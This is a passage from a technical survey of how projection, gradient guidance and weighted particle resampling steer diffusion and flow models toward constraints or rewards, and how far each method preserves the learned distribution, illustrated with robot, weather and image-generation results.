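If x already follows the correct noisy distribution, pₜ(x | C), the first step yields a clean sample from the conditional distribution, and the second adds noise to give a sample from pₜ(x | C) again. The kernel therefore leaves pₜ(x | C) unchanged. Because Gaussian noise can move the state anywhere, no other distribution has this property, and repeating the two steps leads to pₜ(x | C) from any starting point.

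The first step is intractable, so PPR replaces the random draw with a single point. To project "through" the network, a standard optimizer adjusts the noisy state until the network's clean-sample estimate satisfies the constraint, and PPR uses that estimate as x₀. The network has learned that solutions of the equation are continuous, so when the optimizer changes the estimate at one moment, the neighboring moments change too. However, every optimizer step requires a derivative of the whole network. The estimate is also still an average, so early in sampling it can satisfy the constraint without resembling any real sample.

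Replacing a random draw with a single point loses the spread of the distribution. PPR handles only equality constraints, but the normal example shows the effect of the same shortcut under an inequality constraint. At t = 0.5, a state at 0 has a clean-sample estimate of 0. The exact kernel would draw from a tail that starts at 1 and has a mean of 1.32, while an optimizer that stops as soon as the constraint holds would always return 1.

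Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe bound the resulting error. After M repetitions, the Wasserstein distance from the correct noisy distribution is at most

ρᴹ × (initial distance) + Δ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ, which must be below 1, measures how strongly one repetition pulls two different states together, and the initial distance is the distance to PPR's own limiting distribution. Δ is the largest error that the single-point shortcut makes in one repetition. More repetitions shrink the first term but leave the second as it is, so PPR settles on a distribution close to the correct one only if the shortcut is accurate.

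The ablations support each part of the design. When the researchers projected the estimate directly instead of through the network, the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky fields were discontinuous and none satisfied the constraint, no matter how many times the kernel was repeated. Without renoising, the sampler diverged on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation and failed badly on the two-dimensional problems. Repeating the kernel kept improving results on the equation but soon stopped helping on the two-dimensional problems.

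They also compared PPR with six other methods. PDM, Constrained Posterior Sampling (CPS) and HDC project without going through the network. Trust Sampling takes limited steps through the network. Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) and MMPS treat the constraint as a measurement and follow its gradient. In the table, error is the average distance from the true solution, and the smoothness measure should be close to 1.

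| Method | Feasible, equation | Error, equation | Smoothness, equation | Feasible, 2D | Cross-link rate, 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 82.7% | 0.503 | 1.80 | 79.0% | 0.375 |
| Trust Sampling | 0.0% | 0.614 | 2.01 | 0.1% | 0.124 |
| MMPS | 1.0% | 0.830 | 19.28 | 3.6% | 0.340 |
| DPS | 0.0% | 1.089 | 17.11 | 1.0% | 0.279 |
| PDM | 0.8% | 1.137 | 4.48 | 1.4% | 0.002 |
| HDC | 0.0% | 1.152 | 4.36 | 30.3% | 0.375 |
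| CPS | 0.0% | 1.179 | 4.50 | 31.6% | 0.373 |

PPR is far ahead on the equation, and only PPR and Trust Sampling avoid discontinuous fields. The near-zero feasibility of the others is specific to this constraint, the hardest of the three tested. Averaged over all three, PDM reached 57% feasibility and PPR 87%. The test is also a weak check on whether a method preserves proportions, because the equation is deterministic and three snapshots almost determine the whole solution, so there is essentially one right answer.

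On the two-dimensional problems, which test proportions, CPS and HDC come as close to the ideal cross-link rate of 0.5 as PPR does. Raising the number of optimizer steps per projection from 8 to 32 didn't close the remaining gap. The rate went from 0.374 to 0.370, a change well within the variation between problems. This would be expected if the remaining error came from the single-point shortcut, though part of it may come from the reference set, which the researchers built with a tolerance and then adjusted slightly to meet the constraint. Either way, a method can become much better at satisfying a constraint without getting closer to the conditional distribution.

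The weather experiment gave a similar result. The model, Appa, generates 24 hours of global weather, and the constraint is that the state at noon must match the historical record. PPR's average forecast of surface temperature was off by 1.40 degrees, compared with 1.54 for MMPS, the best rival. But the spread of PPR's samples was only 0.59 times its error, while the ratio for MMPS was 0.75 and the ideal is 1. PPR's forecasts were therefore more accurate but also more overconfident, and the same was true for wind, air pressure and rainfall. A forecaster who used PPR's samples to estimate the chance of an unusual storm would probably underestimate it.

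### Steering the whole path

Projection after every step constrains states that nobody will ever use. Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, argue that this is needlessly restrictive and impose the constraint only on the finished sample. They add a push u(t) to the velocity of a flow model and choose it to

minimize cost(x_final) + (w/2) ∫ ‖u(t)‖² dt, subject to x_final being in C

The cost is optional and encodes a preference, such as reaching a target quickly. The second term penalizes large pushes and is meant to keep the samples near the base distribution.

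It keeps each sample near where it would have ended up, but this doesn't preserve the distribution. In the normal example without a cost, the smallest sufficient push moves every sample that was heading below 1 to exactly 1. An exact solution therefore puts 84% of the samples at 1, just as a single projection at the end does. To match the conditional distribution, many of those samples would have to move well past 1, which a penalty on effort discourages.

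Solving the full problem for every sample takes too much computation, so HardFlow works one step at a time. It computes the clean-sample estimate, finds an allowed point that balances a low cost function value against closeness to the estimate, and mixes that point with the noise that the network predicts. Without a cost function, this amounts to projecting the estimate and mixing the same noise back in. Early estimates are poor, so the corrections based on them overshoot, and the pile of samples at the boundary spreads out a little. With ten steps in the normal example, half the samples end between 1 and 1.14, a range that holds about a fifth of the conditional distribution.

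HardFlow enforces constraints well. Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to weave between pillars and avoid obstacles absent from its training. It never collided in 50 trials. Projection after every step was safe in 46% of trials, projection in only the late steps in 76%, and the unsteered policy in 6%. In a maze, HardFlow was again safe every time, while the projection methods alone were safe in at most 30% of trials. All the methods used the same numerical solver, so a likely reason for the difference is that HardFlow gives the solver estimates of finished paths, while the projection methods give it noisy ones. The experiments measured safety, speed and effort, but did not compare HardFlow's paths with the unsteered policy's safe ones. Rejection sampling could have supplied those safe paths at about 17 simulated trials each.

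Lagrangian dual flows dispense with the solver. Kurtz and Davydov (2026), in *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows*, give each constraint a number λ that starts at zero and accumulates the violation during sampling. If g(x) is the amount by which x violates the constraint, each step of length δ is

x ← x − δ [ v(x, t) + (λ + c g(x)) ∇g(x) ]

λ ← λ + δ g(x) / t²

The constant c sets an ordinary penalty, which alone would leave some violation at the end, and the accumulated λ removes the rest. Dividing by t² makes λ respond increasingly fast as the noise runs out, so the violation reaches zero just as the sample is finished. The proof requires smooth constraints whose gradients stay well behaved along the path. In practice, two projection steps at the end remove the remaining numerical error and take little compute.

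Kurtz and Davydov's method planned a path around two obstacles in about 46 milliseconds, while a method that solves an optimization problem at every step took more than two seconds. When they fixed the top half of a handwritten digit, their method completed it cleanly, while a method that projects during sampling met the constraint but left visible artifacts. They guarantee only that samples satisfy the constraints. They say this guarantee doesn't extend to any conditional distribution, and they leave the distribution of the constrained samples to future work.

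### The case for projection

Defenders of projection can argue that guaranteeing that the constraint is met often matters more than avoiding these distortions. If a robot must not break a glass, a kinked path that misses it is better than a smooth path that hits it. Safety filters that project a robot's commands just before it executes them are based on the same reasoning.

The distortion can also be small. If the base model already obeys a rule 99.9% of the time, even the crudest projection moves only one sample in a thousand. Distortion is small for many practical constraints because they hold in the training data and the model breaks them only through small errors. Christopher and colleagues give the example of human motion. Real people neither sink into the floor nor float above it, but generated figures often do both by a small amount. PDM removed these errors completely, with a slightly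 higher FID (0.71, versus 0.63 for an unprojected model of the same design). The KL divergence from the base distribution would be infinite, because the correction moves nearly every sample onto an exact floor height. But real motions obey the same rule, so the base distribution is itself a questionable standard here.

Projection can still work when the constraint is non-convex. On two maps with obstacles that were absent from training, PDM found a collision-free path in every attempt, while the unprojected model succeeded in 77% of attempts on one map and 53% on the other. PDM's paths were about as long as the unprojected model's. Projecting only once, at the end, with the same solver did not improve on the unprojected model. PDM took 383 seconds per path, compared with half a second without projection.

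In some applications there is no conditional distribution to preserve. Christopher and colleagues trained a video model on objects falling under Earth's gravity and then required them to fall as they would on the Moon. The base model essentially never produces such a video, so rejection sampling would find almost no samples to accept, and reweighting would have almost no valid samples to weight. Projection moved the object to the right position in each frame, and the later denoising steps repaired the picture around it. In this case, the user wants a sample outside the learned distribution.

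## Does adding a gradient during sampling keep the learned distribution?

Projection moves a sample to the allowed set without using the model's probabilities. Gradient guidance adds a gradient to each sampling step and otherwise follows the network, so it should stay closer to what the model learned. The exact gradient, ∇ₓ log h(x, t), would produce the conditional or tilted distribution, but practical methods add a different one. To isolate the effect of this difference, we assume here that the reward measures exactly what the user wants, so every distortion comes from the sampler. An inaccurate reward would add further distortion.

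### From a noise-trained classifier to a single estimate

For the earliest version, *classifier guidance*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained an image classifier on noisy pictures and used its gradient. From a half-finished sample, the classifier could estimate the probability that the finished picture would show, say, a goldfinch. That probability is h for the rule "the picture shows a goldfinch", so a perfect classifier would make the guidance exact. But every new rule needs its own classifier trained on noisy samples, and most rewards, such as the distance between a robot's path and a wine glass, make sense only for clean samples.

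*Diffusion posterior sampling*, which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the extra training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, describe the procedure: at each step, the sampler evaluates the reward at the clean-sample estimate x̂₀ and differentiates back through the network. This replaces

log h(x, t) = log E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ = x]

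with

λ r(x̂₀(x, t))

The two expressions agree at the end of sampling, when only one clean sample is still possible, but can differ greatly at the start, when x̂₀ is an average of many. *QPILOTS* (2026), which applies this kind of guidance to robots, notes that the replacement is biased when the possible clean samples fall into several groups. The replacement is also biased when there is only one group.

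### What the approximation does to a bell curve

Dandapanthula and Boffi worked out the bias in a case where every quantity has a formula. The base distribution is a Gaussian with variance σ², and the reward is −‖x − a‖², which falls with the squared distance from a target a. In one dimension, the clean samples that are still possible at a given noisy state also follow a Gaussian. Its mean is x̂₀, and its variance, s², shrinks from σ² at pure noise to zero at the end. Averaging exp(λ r) over this Gaussian gives

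log h(x, t) = −λ (x̂₀ − a)² / (1 + 2λs²) + terms that do not depend on x

Guidance with a single estimate leaves out the denominator, so it pushes in the right direction but too strongly, by a factor of 1 + 2λs². The exact push is weaker because a state whose average completion is far from the target can still have some completions near it, and these contribute most to the average of exp(λ r). When much of the completion is still undecided, moving the average therefore matters less than the single estimate implies.

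Dandapanthula and Boffi analyze a slightly different estimator, which draws k random particles from the clean samples still possible and averages exp(λ r) over them. With one particle and very small steps, the randomness averages out, and in this Gaussian case the remaining push is the same as the one from the clean-sample estimate. Their formulas for k = 1 therefore describe both methods.

Exact tilting moves the mean a fraction 2λσ²/(1 + 2λσ²) of the way to the target and leaves 1/(1 + 2λσ²) of the variance. With one particle, the mean moves a fraction

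√(πλσ²) · exp(−λσ²) · erfi(√(λσ²))

of the way, where erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z. The remaining share of the variance is exp(−2λσ²).

| Steering strength λσ² | Shift of mean, exact | Shift of mean, one particle | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

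Weak steering samples from the tilted distribution almost exactly, but at λσ² = 1 the guided mean overshoots the target and the samples are bunched far too tightly. For example, if the base distribution is a standard normal and the target is 3, the tilted distribution has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.58, while guidance produces a mean of 3.23 and a standard deviation of 0.37. Half of the guided samples exceed 3.23, compared with only 1.7% of samples from the tilted distribution.

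The guided samples have a higher average reward than the exact tilt (−0.19 against −1.33), but they are also further from the base distribution, with a KL divergence of 5.8 nats instead of 2.2. Gaining reward while losing fidelity in this way is called *reward hacking*. Here the approximation alone causes it, without the flawed reward that people usually blame.

One fix is to replace the estimate with a real sample by running the flow from the current state to its end and differentiating the reward through the whole run. Dandapanthula and Boffi also analyzed this method. With λ and σ both equal to 1, it moves the mean 0.96 of the way, so it doesn't overshoot, but it leaves only 0.2% of the variance. A deterministic run gives only one endpoint, so the calculation still ignores the spread of the other possible endpoints.

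### Why more particles hardly help

With infinitely many particles, the average of exp(λ r) equals h and the bias disappears, but it shrinks slowly as particles are added. For the Gaussian, using k particles instead of one changes the push by an amount proportional to a weighted average of k draws from a normal distribution. That average can't exceed the largest draw, which on average is at most √(2 log k). The error that needs correcting grows in proportion to the distance between the clean-sample estimate and the target, so a few particles correct little of it when that distance is large.

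Dandapanthula and Boffi use this to prove that k particles can move the finished samples from where one particle would have put them by at most a constant times √log k. Going from 8 particles to 64 raises that limit by only 41% and takes eight times as much computation. In a two-dimensional test with λσ² = 1.5, adding particles did not remove the excess concentration. The theorem limits how much adding particles can help, so it matters most when the bias is large. If steering is weak, a few particles may be enough because there is little to correct.

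*QPILOTS* gives a more encouraging guarantee. With K sampling steps and N particles per step, the Wasserstein distance from the tilted distribution is at most C(1/√K + 1/√N). The two results are compatible because C doesn't depend on K or N but can be very large when steering is strong. The guarantee assumes that the particles come from exactly the right distribution and that the push has the size the theory prescribes. The robot experiments in *QPILOTS* instead draw particles from a trained approximation and rescale the push to a multiple of the velocity.

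### Damping the push

Since the single estimate exaggerates the push by a known factor in the Gaussian case, one can simply divide by it. Dandapanthula and Boffi's *reward damping* replaces the constant λ with

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λs²), where s² = σ²t² / (t² + (1 − t)²σ²)

With λ and σ equal to 1, the strength is a third of λ at pure noise, half of λ at t = 0.5, and all of λ at the end. For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, this schedule restores the exact tilt without extra runs of the network. A smaller constant λ can't restore it. Lowering λ to 0.44 gives the correct mean but leaves 41% of the variance instead of 33%.

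Real image distributions have no single σ, so users have to tune it. Dandapanthula and Boffi tried this on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model, with 28 sampling steps and guidance at five of them. One reward measured how blue the picture was, and another measured how much brighter a circle in the top right corner was than the rest of the picture. A third, ImageReward, is a network that predicts which pictures people prefer.

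Undamped guidance removed a welder while brightening the circle, and removed the orange from a fox's fur while making the picture bluer. With ImageReward, it produced an archaeologist without the brush specified in the prompt. The damped versions kept the welder, the orange fur and the brush. They looked at least as good as pictures guided with eight particles and used an eighth of the computation per guided step.

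This evidence consists of grids of four pictures per setting, without measurements. The damped fox runs used λ = 100 and σ = 0.1, which keeps the strength between 33 and 35 until the noise level falls below 0.3. For most of sampling, damping was therefore equivalent to a constant push a third as strong. The undamped fox runs used strengths of 100 and 50, so the weaker push alone might have preserved the fur. For a picture of an Indian market, though, damping started at a strength of about 67, higher than the undamped run's 50, and still gave a more balanced picture. Every run also rescaled the gradient to unit length, which the theory doesn't include. The experiments show that less aggressive guidance can keep more of the scene, but they don't isolate the benefit of the damping schedule.

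### Guidance and distant modes

When the base distribution has several separate humps, or *modes*, tilting should change how often each mode appears as well as where samples fall within it. The exact gradient can, through h, pull a sample towards a distant mode if the reward there is high enough. But the one-particle gradient depends on the slope of the reward at a predicted clean sample, which usually lies in the mode the sample is already heading for, so a high reward in another mode has almost no influence.

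Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for an extreme case. The distribution has two equal humps, one on each side of zero, and the reward is lower by a fixed amount R for negative samples. Exact tilting puts a fraction 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) of the samples on the positive side, which is 99.3% if λR = 5. But the reward is flat except for a jump at zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Guidance with any finite number of particles therefore leaves the split at 50:50. In their simulation, 50.2% of samples were positive.

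Best-of-n can choose between the modes because it compares rewards and does not need their gradient. Running n guided samples and keeping the best puts a fraction 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the results on the positive side. The simulation gave 74.0% for n = 2, 93.1% for n = 4 and 99.6% for n = 8, close to the formula.

This corrects the choice of mode, but it doesn't generally put the right proportion of samples in each mode. If λR were 1, exact tilting would put 73% of samples on the positive side. Best-of-2 would come close, at 75%, but only by coincidence, and best-of-8 would give 99.6%. Methods that weight and resample candidates are designed to produce the correct proportions.

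Guidance did shift samples towards the better mode when Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the jump in the reward with a smooth bump centered on the positive side. But it was still far from the exact result on a checkerboard, where the base distribution was uniform over 18 separate squares and the reward peaked near the center. The exact samples had a total variance of 0.46, compared with 1.93 for guidance with one particle and 1.40 with eight, because too many guided samples stayed in distant squares. So the same method can make samples too concentrated within a mode and too spread out across modes.

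In the wine glass example, suppose guidance pushes each of the 60 straight reaches in every 100 towards the nearer side of the glass, and half go each way. The arm would then pass on the left 60 times and on the right 40 times, instead of the 75 and 25 of the conditional distribution. The demonstrations don't support this 60–40 split, which results from where the straight paths cross the glass.

For FLUX.1, Dandapanthula and Boffi tested mode selection with a prompt for a desert diner whose neon sign glows "ECLIPSE DINER". A vision-language model scored each picture by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The average over 20 unguided pictures was 0.78. Guidance with one particle at strength 100 lowered it to 0.63, even though it followed the gradient of this score. Damping raised it to 0.83. Guidance with eight particles scored 0.78,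 but it ran at strength 50, so the extra particles may not be why it scored higher than guidance with one.

Choosing the best of several pictures had a larger effect than guidance, so the starting noise mattered more on this task. The best of four unguided pictures averaged 0.89, and all four methods scored between 0.90 and 0.91 when the best of sixteen was kept. An unguided picture took 7 to 15 seconds and a guided one 11 to 23, so two unguided pictures took somewhat longer than one guided picture. The better of two unguided pictures averaged 0.86, slightly above damped guidance, though the difference is within the margin of error.

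### Gradients at noisy states

Some methods skip the clean-sample estimate and evaluate the reward directly at the noisy state. This saves computation, but the reward has no meaning there. In robotics, the reward is often a *critic*, a network that estimates the total reward the robot will collect if it takes a given action now. The critic is trained only on clean actions, so nothing constrains its gradient at noisy ones.

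The reward gradient at a noisy state can point the wrong way even if the reward is perfect everywhere. Suppose the best action is 2. At t = 0.5, noisy versions of that action cluster around 1, since the mixing formula halves the clean value. A noisy state at 1.5 is already too high, but the gradient of −(x − 2)² there pushes it higher. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this error in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, using a one-dimensional policy with three modes and a reward equal to the negative squared distance from the best action. Guidance from noisy states missed the best action at all three strengths they tried, while guidance from clean estimates reached it.

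They then compared five ways of obtaining the critic's gradient on simulated manipulation tasks from OGBench, a robotics benchmark. All five started from the same critic and steered a flow policy trained by imitation. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five tasks per environment and ten training runs.

| Source of the gradient | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle | Scene | Average |
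|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at the noisy action | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| Second critic trained on noisy actions | 37.1 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 85.9 | 42.3 |
| Critic at the end of the full flow, differentiated through every step | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 |
| Critic at the clean-sample estimate, differentiated through the network | 62.1 | 9.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 48.4 |
| Critic at the clean-sample estimate, network derivative left out | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |

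Evaluating the critic at an estimate of the clean action did best on average. Training a critic on noisy actions, much as classifier guidance does, was no better than applying the ordinary critic to noisy actions it wasn't trained on. Differentiating through the full flow more closely captures the true effect of changing the noisy action, but it did worst on average. Zhou and colleagues found that this gradient changes sharply with small changes in the noisy action.

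The winning method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), takes the critic's gradient at the clean estimate x̂₀ and adds it to the flow as if any change to the noisy action changed the clean one by the same amount. This is cruder than diffusion posterior sampling, which includes the derivative of x̂₀ with respect to the noisy action. That derivative equals (1 − t)/t² times the covariance of the clean actions still possible given the noisy one, so multiplying the critic's gradient by it removes any component in a direction in which those actions don't vary. If every demonstration holds the gripper level, the derivative prevents the critic from tilting it.

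Leaving the derivative out removes this protection but makes the guidance steadier. Zhou and colleagues found that the derivative's instability outweighed its benefit, although a regularized version performed about as well as leaving it out. They also suspect that a one-step clean estimate works better than the end of the full flow partly because it ties the action less tightly to the dataset's distribution, so the policy can concentrate on its better modes. That may help complete tasks, but it departs from the base distribution. Their experiments measure success and don't test whether the actions follow the tilted distribution.

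Zhou and colleagues measured how far guided actions were from those in the dataset. Gradients at noisy actions produced the most distant actions. The critic gave these the highest values, above even the best-of-n samples, but the high values did not lead to success. Too much guidance also hurt QGF, which they attribute to actions leaving the range of the data.

### What the network predicts

Every method based on clean estimates depends on how accurate they are. A diffusion network can predict the noise, the velocity or the clean sample itself. With perfect predictions the choice would make no difference, since each one determines the others. Lee and Lee point out that real networks make errors, and that converting a prediction into a clean estimate changes their size:

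- from predicted noise, the error is t/(1 − t) times the network's error
- from predicted velocity, it is t times the network's error
- from a predicted clean sample, it is the network's error itself

At t = 0.95, early in sampling, the factor for noise is 19. Guidance then relies on a poor estimate while the sampler is determining the image's overall layout. The score's pull towards realistic samples is also weakest at this point, so it does little to correct a bad guidance step.

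The errors also differ in size. Researchers often picture realistic samples as lying near a *manifold*, a thin curved surface inside the larger space of all possible samples. A network that predicts clean samples only has to output points on this surface, while one that predicts noise has to be accurate in every dimension of the space. Lee and Lee tested this with two crossed lines embedded in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. They trained otherwise identical networks to predict each of the three targets and applied diffusion posterior sampling. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of the guided samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted clean samples, 21.5% when it predicted velocity, and 0.5% when it predicted noise.

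Guidance may not explain all of this gap. The networks' internal layers were 256 units wide, too narrow to carry a general 512-dimensional noise vector, so the noise-predicting network may have been weak even without guidance. Lee and Lee cite a comparison of image models without this kind of guidance in which predicting noise gave an FID of 372 and predicting clean images gave 8.6.

Lee and Lee's larger test guided fully trained image models of similar quality towards 143 bird species. One classifier supplied the gradient and a second judged the results. They measured accuracy and the FID between the guided pictures and real photographs of the birds. The table compares three of the models at guidance strengths where the second classifier recognized the intended species in about 26.6% of pictures.

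| Model | Network predicts | FID against real birds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | Clean image | 32.9 |
| SiT | Velocity | 34.7 |
| DiT | Noise | 38.1 |

JiT-H differs from the other two in size and architecture, and it works on pixels rather than compressed images. The fairest comparison is between SiT and DiT, which share an architecture and a compressed representation, and there predicting velocity does better by 3.4 points. Stronger guidance raised DiT's accuracy to 29.6%, but many of the birds it generated then had the same pose and dark background. PixelFlow, which predicts velocity from pixels, improved from 44.1 to 36.2 under moderate guidance and worsened to 47.7 under strong guidance. JiT-H kept improving, reaching 30.6 at the strongest setting.

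Most papers report accuracy, which alone would have hidden these differences. Of the 17 papers on guidance methods in Lee and Lee's survey, only two measured precision (whether samples are realistic) and recall (whether they cover the range of real samples).

### Where guidance stays close

The Gaussian formula suggests when a single estimate is good enough. The error factor, 1 + 2λs², is close to 1 if steering is weak or if little uncertainty about the clean sample remains. The error comes from the curvature of the reward. If the reward is linear and the base distribution is Gaussian, averaging exp(λ r) shifts log h by the same amount at every x, so guidance with a single estimate is exact. For a smooth reward, the accuracy of a single estimate depends on whether the reward is nearly linear over the range of clean samples still possible.

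Small steps average out the randomness of the particles and reduce the error from treating the push as constant during a step. But they do not remove the bias of the single estimate, which Dandapanthula and Boffi found even in the limit of infinitely small steps.

How much the bias matters depends on what the user needs. *QPILOTS* compared the clean-sample estimate with particles from a trained sampler on 50 OGBench tasks. The success rate was 44% with the estimate and 48% with particles after training on recorded data alone, and 89% and 90% after further training in the simulator. On six other tasks with π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, the estimate did better on five. The particle sampler may have done worse because its training data covered only part of π0.5's training data.

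These success rates don't show whether either version reproduces the tilted distribution. Still, guidance is well suited to a task such as keeping a full cup nearly upright, because the penalty changes smoothly and a mild push is enough. It is less suited to avoiding the wine glass, where the penalty is flat until the path comes close, then rises steeply, and the allowed paths lie on two separate sides.

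## Does weighting and resampling many candidates keep the learned distribution?

SMC resampling is designed to sample distant modes in the right proportions, which gradient guidance and best-of-n usually fail to do. With infinitely many particles, it samples exactly from the tilted or conditional distribution, but users often run only four or eight.

### Propose, weight, resample

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, give the method a general form called *Feynman-Kac steering*, after a formula that links weighted random paths to differential equations. For a diffusion model, it runs as follows:

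1. Start N particles from independent noise, with equal weights.
2. Propose: move each particle by one random denoising step.
3. Weight: multiply each particle's weight by a *potential* G, a positive number that is larger for more promising states.
4. Resample: draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and make the weights equal again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone.

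The potentials can take many forms, as long as their product along every path equals exp(λ r(x₀)). The simplest choice sets them all to 1 until the last step. The sampler then finishes N ordinary samples and draws from them in proportion to exp(λ r). A more informative choice uses previews. Let ĥ(x, t) = exp(λ r(x̂₀(x, t))) be the usual stand-in for the completion probability h, and set

G = ĥ(new state) / ĥ(old state)

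Each step multiplies a particle's weight by the ratio of its new ĥ to its previous one, so a particle gains weight when its estimated clean sample scores better. Over a whole path the intermediate values cancel, leaving exp(λ r(x₀)) divided by the starting value of ĥ. At pure noise, an ideal estimate of the clean sample is the same for every particle, so the starting value is a constant and doesn't affect the particles' relative weights.

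The choice of potentials changes how many particles the sampler needs, but not the distribution it approaches as that number grows. With infinitely many particles, the share that have followed a given path after each round is proportional to the path's base probability times its potentials so far. At the end, this share is p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z, the tilted distribution. If an early potential multiplies the weight of left-going robot paths by four when their reward doesn't justify it, later potentials must divide it by four, so the final proportions are unaffected. With eight particles, however, resampling after the early step may eliminate every right-going path, and later weights can't restore them.

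Singhal and colleagues compared three potentials on the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1, using a reward that predicts human preference. The "difference" potential is the ratio above, "max" uses the best preview so far, and "sum" adds up all previews. On GenEval, which tests whether images show what the prompt asks for, four particles averaged 0.578 with difference, 0.616 with max and 0.569 with sum. All three potentials converge to the same distribution as the number of particles grows, so at least two of them must still have been some way from it with four. With eight particles, the gap between max and difference roughly halved. The max potential also left the particles less varied, because it more strongly favors those that currently score highest.

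The potentials must also stay positive wherever an allowed ending is still possible. If the sampler gives zero weight to a particle whose blended early preview runs through the wine glass, it loses paths that would have gone around the glass, and adding particles doesn't recover them.

The two-hump example from the discussion of guidance shows how fast the error shrinks as the number of candidates, N, grows. With λR = 1, 73% of samples should fall on the positive side. If we generate N unguided samples and draw one with probability proportional to its weight, it is positive 62% of the time for N = 2, 71% for N = 8 and 72.5% for N = 32. The remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/N. It arises because the weights are divided by their random total, so a shortage of positive samples lowers the chance of drawing one by more than an equal surplus raises it.

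### Making copies separate

Resampling produces duplicates, which are useful only if they go on to different endings. In a deterministic flow, copies never separate.

Qu and Liu (2026), in *TFTF*, solve this by adding noise to the flow together with a term that cancels the noise's effect on the overall distribution. In the notation used here, a step of length δ becomes

x ← x − δ v(x, t) + δ a s(x, t) + √(2aδ) ε

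The first change to x is the ordinary flow step. The other two make up a Langevin step, whose pull towards common states balances its noise. For a standard normal distribution with aδ = 0.05, the pull multiplies every value by 0.95 and the noise adds a variance of 0.1. The variance goes from 1 to 1.0025, and the excess disappears as the steps shrink. The particles move, but their distribution at each noise level stays the same. Setting a = 0 leaves only the deterministic flow, and a larger a separates copies faster but requires smaller steps.

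The extra term doesn't require a second network, since the score can be computed from the velocity: s(x, t) = −[x + (1 − t) v(x, t)] / t. Qu and Liu add noise and resample only in the middle of generation. Early previews carry too little information to rank particles, and late in sampling the broad features have settled, so copies would differ only in detail.

### Weights that repair guidance

When good samples are rare, unguided particles seldom come near them. The *Twisted Diffusion Sampler*, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore moves its particles with gradient guidance and uses the weights to correct the bias. Let V = log ĥ, and let ζ be the standard deviation of the noise in one denoising step. Guidance shifts the step by ζ²∇V. For the simplest way of taking steps, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte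 Carlo*, write the change in a particle's log weight as

V(x′, t′) − V(x, t) − ζ ∇V(x, t) · ε − (ζ²/2) ‖∇V(x, t)‖²

where x is the old state, x′ the new one, and ε the noise that the sampler drew. The first two terms reward an improved preview, as before. The last two are the log of a ratio: how likely the unguided model was to make this move, divided by how likely the guided one was. They take back the credit for progress that the push itself produced. A particle that landed where the base model would rarely go loses weight. The sampler has already computed ∇V and ε, so the correction requires no further runs of the network.

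If V were exactly log h, the four terms would cancel in the limit of small steps, so every particle would keep the same weight and the guided sampler would be exact without reweighting. With an approximate V, the weights vary more as the approximation gets worse. Without weighting, the approximation causes a fixed bias that remains however many particles are used. Weighting replaces that bias with a random error that can be removed by adding particles.

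*Feynman-Kac correctors*, which Skreta and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same idea in continuous time. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, explain them through an equation for the distribution q that the user wants at each moment, with time running from noise to data:

∂q/∂t = −∇ · (q u) + q g

The first term on the right describes particles moving with velocity u, and the second describes probability growing or shrinking in place at rate g. Each particle follows u while its log weight accumulates g. For a tilted target with no added push, g is the rate at which V rises along the path. The original correctors handle, for example, products of two models. Adding the two models' scores gives the wrong distribution, and g measures the error. Mattar and Freedman extend the correctors to arbitrary combinations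 of models with an optional reward, and test them on Gaussians and handwritten digits.

Weighting can correct the probability of a region only if some particle reaches it. In the earlier example with a standard normal base and a target at 3, half of the tilted distribution lies below 2, but only about one guided sample in 2,400 does. A few dozen weighted samples would usually miss that half, and their weights would not show that it was missing.

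With good guidance, the correction works well. Subedi and colleagues used it to estimate how often a climate model produces hot and dry extremes over the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. For events with probabilities between one in a thousand and one in 100,000, their sampler was 9 to 1,413 times as efficient as plain sampling. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, p(C), for any number of particles and any steering reward. Poor steering only makes the estimate noisier. The samples are not guaranteed to be unbiased, because drawing them involves dividing each weight by the total weight, which is random.

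### When a few particles stand for many

If 1% of the base model's samples satisfy a rule, there is a 92% chance that none of eight unguided samples will. Resampling during generation improves the odds only if early previews show which particles are likely to comply.

Even when good particles exist, one may carry most of the weight. The standard measure is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

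Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9, so averages over them are about as reliable as averages over two independent samples. In high dimensions, small differences accumulate over many steps, and Qu and Liu say that one particle often ends up outweighing all the others.

Resampling evens out the weights but reduces diversity, because the high-weight particle now appears several times. The copies may diverge later, but they share everything the sampler had fixed before resampling, which may include the layout of a picture or the side on which the robot arm passes the glass.

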